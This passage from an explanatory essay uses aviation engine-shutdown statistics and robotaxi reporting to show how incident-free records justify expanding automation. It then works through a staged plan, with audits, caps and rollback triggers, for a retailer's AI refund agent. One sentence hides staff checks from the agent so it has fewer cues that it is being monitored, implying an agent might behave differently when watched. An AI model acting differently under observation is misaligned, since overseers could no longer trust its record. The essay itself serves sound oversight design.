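A record of this length can separate a good engine from a poor one. If an engine's true rate were 0.05, it would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 hours. The same hours without a crash would be very weak evidence that crashes are rare. They amount to 125,000 flight hours for a twin-engine aircraft, which puts an upper bound on the crash rate of about one every 42,000 flight hours.

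The shutdown rate is more informative because engineers can calculate how likely a shutdown is to lead to disaster. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine stops once in 50,000 hours, so a twin-engine aircraft loses one about once in 25,000 hours. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft loses both engines about once in 417 million flight hours. To establish that rate from the absence of double failures, engineers would need 1.25 billion flight hours without one.

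This reasoning, which is simplified and isn't the FAA's own risk model, depends heavily on the engines failing independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake, the aircraft would lose both about once in 24 million hours, nearly 18 times as often as if the failures were independent. Besides considering the engine record, the FAA requires at least three independent sources of electrical power, restricts maintenance that could introduce the same error into both engines, and sets rules for fuel and cargo fires, since a long diversion also has dangers unrelated to the engines.

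Manufacturers also had to list every shutdown and its cause and, unless the rate was already low enough, find a remedy where one was feasible. Under the earlier guidance, an aircraft could move from 120 to 180 minutes after a year of service if its remedies would bring the rate down to 0.02. The FAA continued to monitor the worldwide rate after approval and could withdraw permission. Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its level in the 1980s. Better engines surely explain much of that decline, but the expansion at least did not happen faster than the engines improved.

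Manufacturers can also qualify with little or no service experience. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route that replaces the 250,000 hours with design analysis, engine tests, trial diversions and a system for tracking every problem. A mixed route requires 15,000 engine-hours and most of the same tests. The quiet hours were valuable for what engineers could learn from them, which they could also learn from other evidence.

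### When a precursor predicts harm

An engine shutdown is a *precursor*, an event that can lead to harm but usually doesn't. The rate of harm by that route is

rate of harm = rate of the precursor × share of precursors that end in harm

Because precursors are more common, an operator can measure their rate fairly quickly, but counting them does not by itself tighten the bound on the loss rate. Suppose the refund agent proposes 30 bad refunds in 3,000 requests, and a fixed check stops all 30. The precursor rate is 1%, and the upper bound on the share that gets past the check is about 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, the same bound that the rule of three gives for 3,000 requests without a loss.

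The operator gains only if it has separate evidence about the second factor. For aircraft, that evidence is the measured shutdown rate and the length of the diversion. The retailer could send 3,000 invented bad refunds through the check. If the check stops every one, at most about 0.1% of bad refunds get through, and the bound on the rate of loss falls to about 1 in 100,000. The invented refunds have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and they have to vary, because a thousand copies of one mistake would count as far fewer than a thousand tests.

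Some precursors are poor guides to readiness. California requires companies to report *disengagements*, cases where a test driver switches off the automated driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, by the law firm Fenwick, quotes executives who say these counts are of little use for judging readiness. Companies have an interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair, because the count depends on how cautious the driver is. Likewise, the number of an agent's refunds that reviewers reject depends on how cautious the reviewers are. The share of disengagements that would have ended in a crash also differs between companies, so their totals are hard to compare.

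A precursor also fails to warn of harm that can occur without it. Waymo's crash rate, for instance, hardly reflected its cars' failures around stopped school buses. The link between precursor and harm can also change, so a company that starts driving its cars on motorways can't assume that the same share of errors will end harmlessly.

Tracking several kinds of precursor makes it less likely that a route to harm is missed. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages between testing with a safety driver and full commercial service. Companies would advance based on their record of collisions, unplanned stops, disengagements, obstruction of emergency crews and vehicles that staff have to retrieve. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that acceptable safety involves more than counting crashes,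 and that people who see reports of robotaxis driving on light-rail tracks or into floodwater will find it hard to accept a statistical case that the cars are safer than human drivers. Such events can justify holding back an expansion even when nobody has been hurt, but their absence is weaker evidence in favour of expanding.

### A plan for the refund agent

The retailer's agent handles 20 requests a day, and staff approve every refund. The retailer wants to drop the approval step for refunds of up to $50 and eventually use the agent in all its shops, which receive 5,000 requests a day. It can plan these changes so that a quiet period is only part of the evidence for making them.

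Before the pilot starts, the retailer defines an incident as any decision by the agent to pay a refund that the written policy doesn't allow. The decision counts even if staff stop the payment, so careful reviewers can't make the agent look better than it is. The agent can't see staff checking the refunds, so it has one fewer cue that it is being monitored.

Auditors compare each decision with the order and the courier's records. To test how well they catch errors, a colleague secretly adds 60 bad refunds of different kinds to the decisions they review. If the auditors find all 60, the retailer can be 95% confident that they detect at least 95% of such errors. If they miss several, the retailer improves the audit before relying on the record.

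**Setting the loss.** The retailer decides that it can afford $500 in bad refunds per six-week stage, or ten at $50 each. After *n* quiet requests, with the usual correction for detection, the upper bound on expected incidents in the next *m* is 3*m* ÷ (0.95 × *n*). A stage three times as long as the record gives 9.5 incidents, or about $474. (Since the bound combines two 95% statements, the retailer can be at least 90% sure of it.)

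| Six-week stage | Requests a day | Requests in the stage | Quiet requests before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with approval | 20 | 840 | 0 |
| First without approval | 60 | 2,520 | 840 |
| Second | 240 | 10,080 | 3,360 |
| Third | 960 | 40,320 | 13,440 |
| Fourth | 3,840 | 161,280 | 53,760 |
| Fifth | 5,000 | 210,000 | 215,040 |

If nothing went wrong, the agent could work in every shop after 30 weeks. The retailer needs no prior confidence in the agent, because it can afford the incidents that the record can't rule out. But few agents would go that long without an incident. After one incident, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74 and the next stage can be only twice as long as the record. An agent that makes one bad decision in 10,000 would use up the $500 in about 100,000 requests, so its workload would stop growing at roughly 2,400 requests a day unless the retailer accepted a larger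 loss.

Audits cost money, but checking fewer decisions slows the expansion. If the auditors checked a random fifth of refunds, they would detect only about 19% of errors, and the next stage could be 0.6 times as long as the record instead of three times as long.

The calculation concerns averages, but fraudsters may discover a trick and share it overnight. During the first stage without approval, the payment system therefore limits automatic refunds to $50 each and $1,500 a day. The auditors finish checking each day's refunds by the end of the next day, so even if every refund were fraudulent, the retailer would lose at most $3,000 before somebody noticed. That limit holds regardless of the system's past record, provided that the retailer has tested the cap.

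So far the agent has handled requests about late parcels and wrong sizes. If the retailer added claims that a parcel never arrived, these would make up 10% of the work, and staff would continue to approve them until the agent had its own record with them. The agent would need 94 runs on these claims without an observed incident to match the testing from the 840 earlier requests, in proportion to their share of the work. It would need 360 if easy refunds raised that share to 30%. The retailer can collect many of these runs in an afternoon by replaying old claims whose outcome it knows, but it should also pay testers to invent false ones.

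**Narrowing the scope.** Before the first stage without approval, the retailer writes down that six confirmed bad refunds will bring the approval step back. An agent that makes one bad refund per 1,000 requests has about a 4% chance of reaching six, and an agent four times worse has about a 92% chance. Later stages need their own numbers, worked out the same way before they begin. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* proposes a similar rule for robotaxis, in which a company starts a trial and withdraws the cars if incidents occur too often.

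Some events restore the approval requirement immediately. One payment above the cap means a safeguard has failed. A sudden rise in refunds that the fixed check blocks means the agent or its customers have changed. A new model from the supplier also sends the agent back to supervised work, since the old record comes from a different system.

Raising the cap to $1,000 would be a separate expansion. The $500 budget would then cover only half of one bad refund at that cap, so the first stage could be less than a sixth as long as the record, even before allowing for the extra fraud that larger refunds attract. The retailer would do better to have staff approve any refund above $50.
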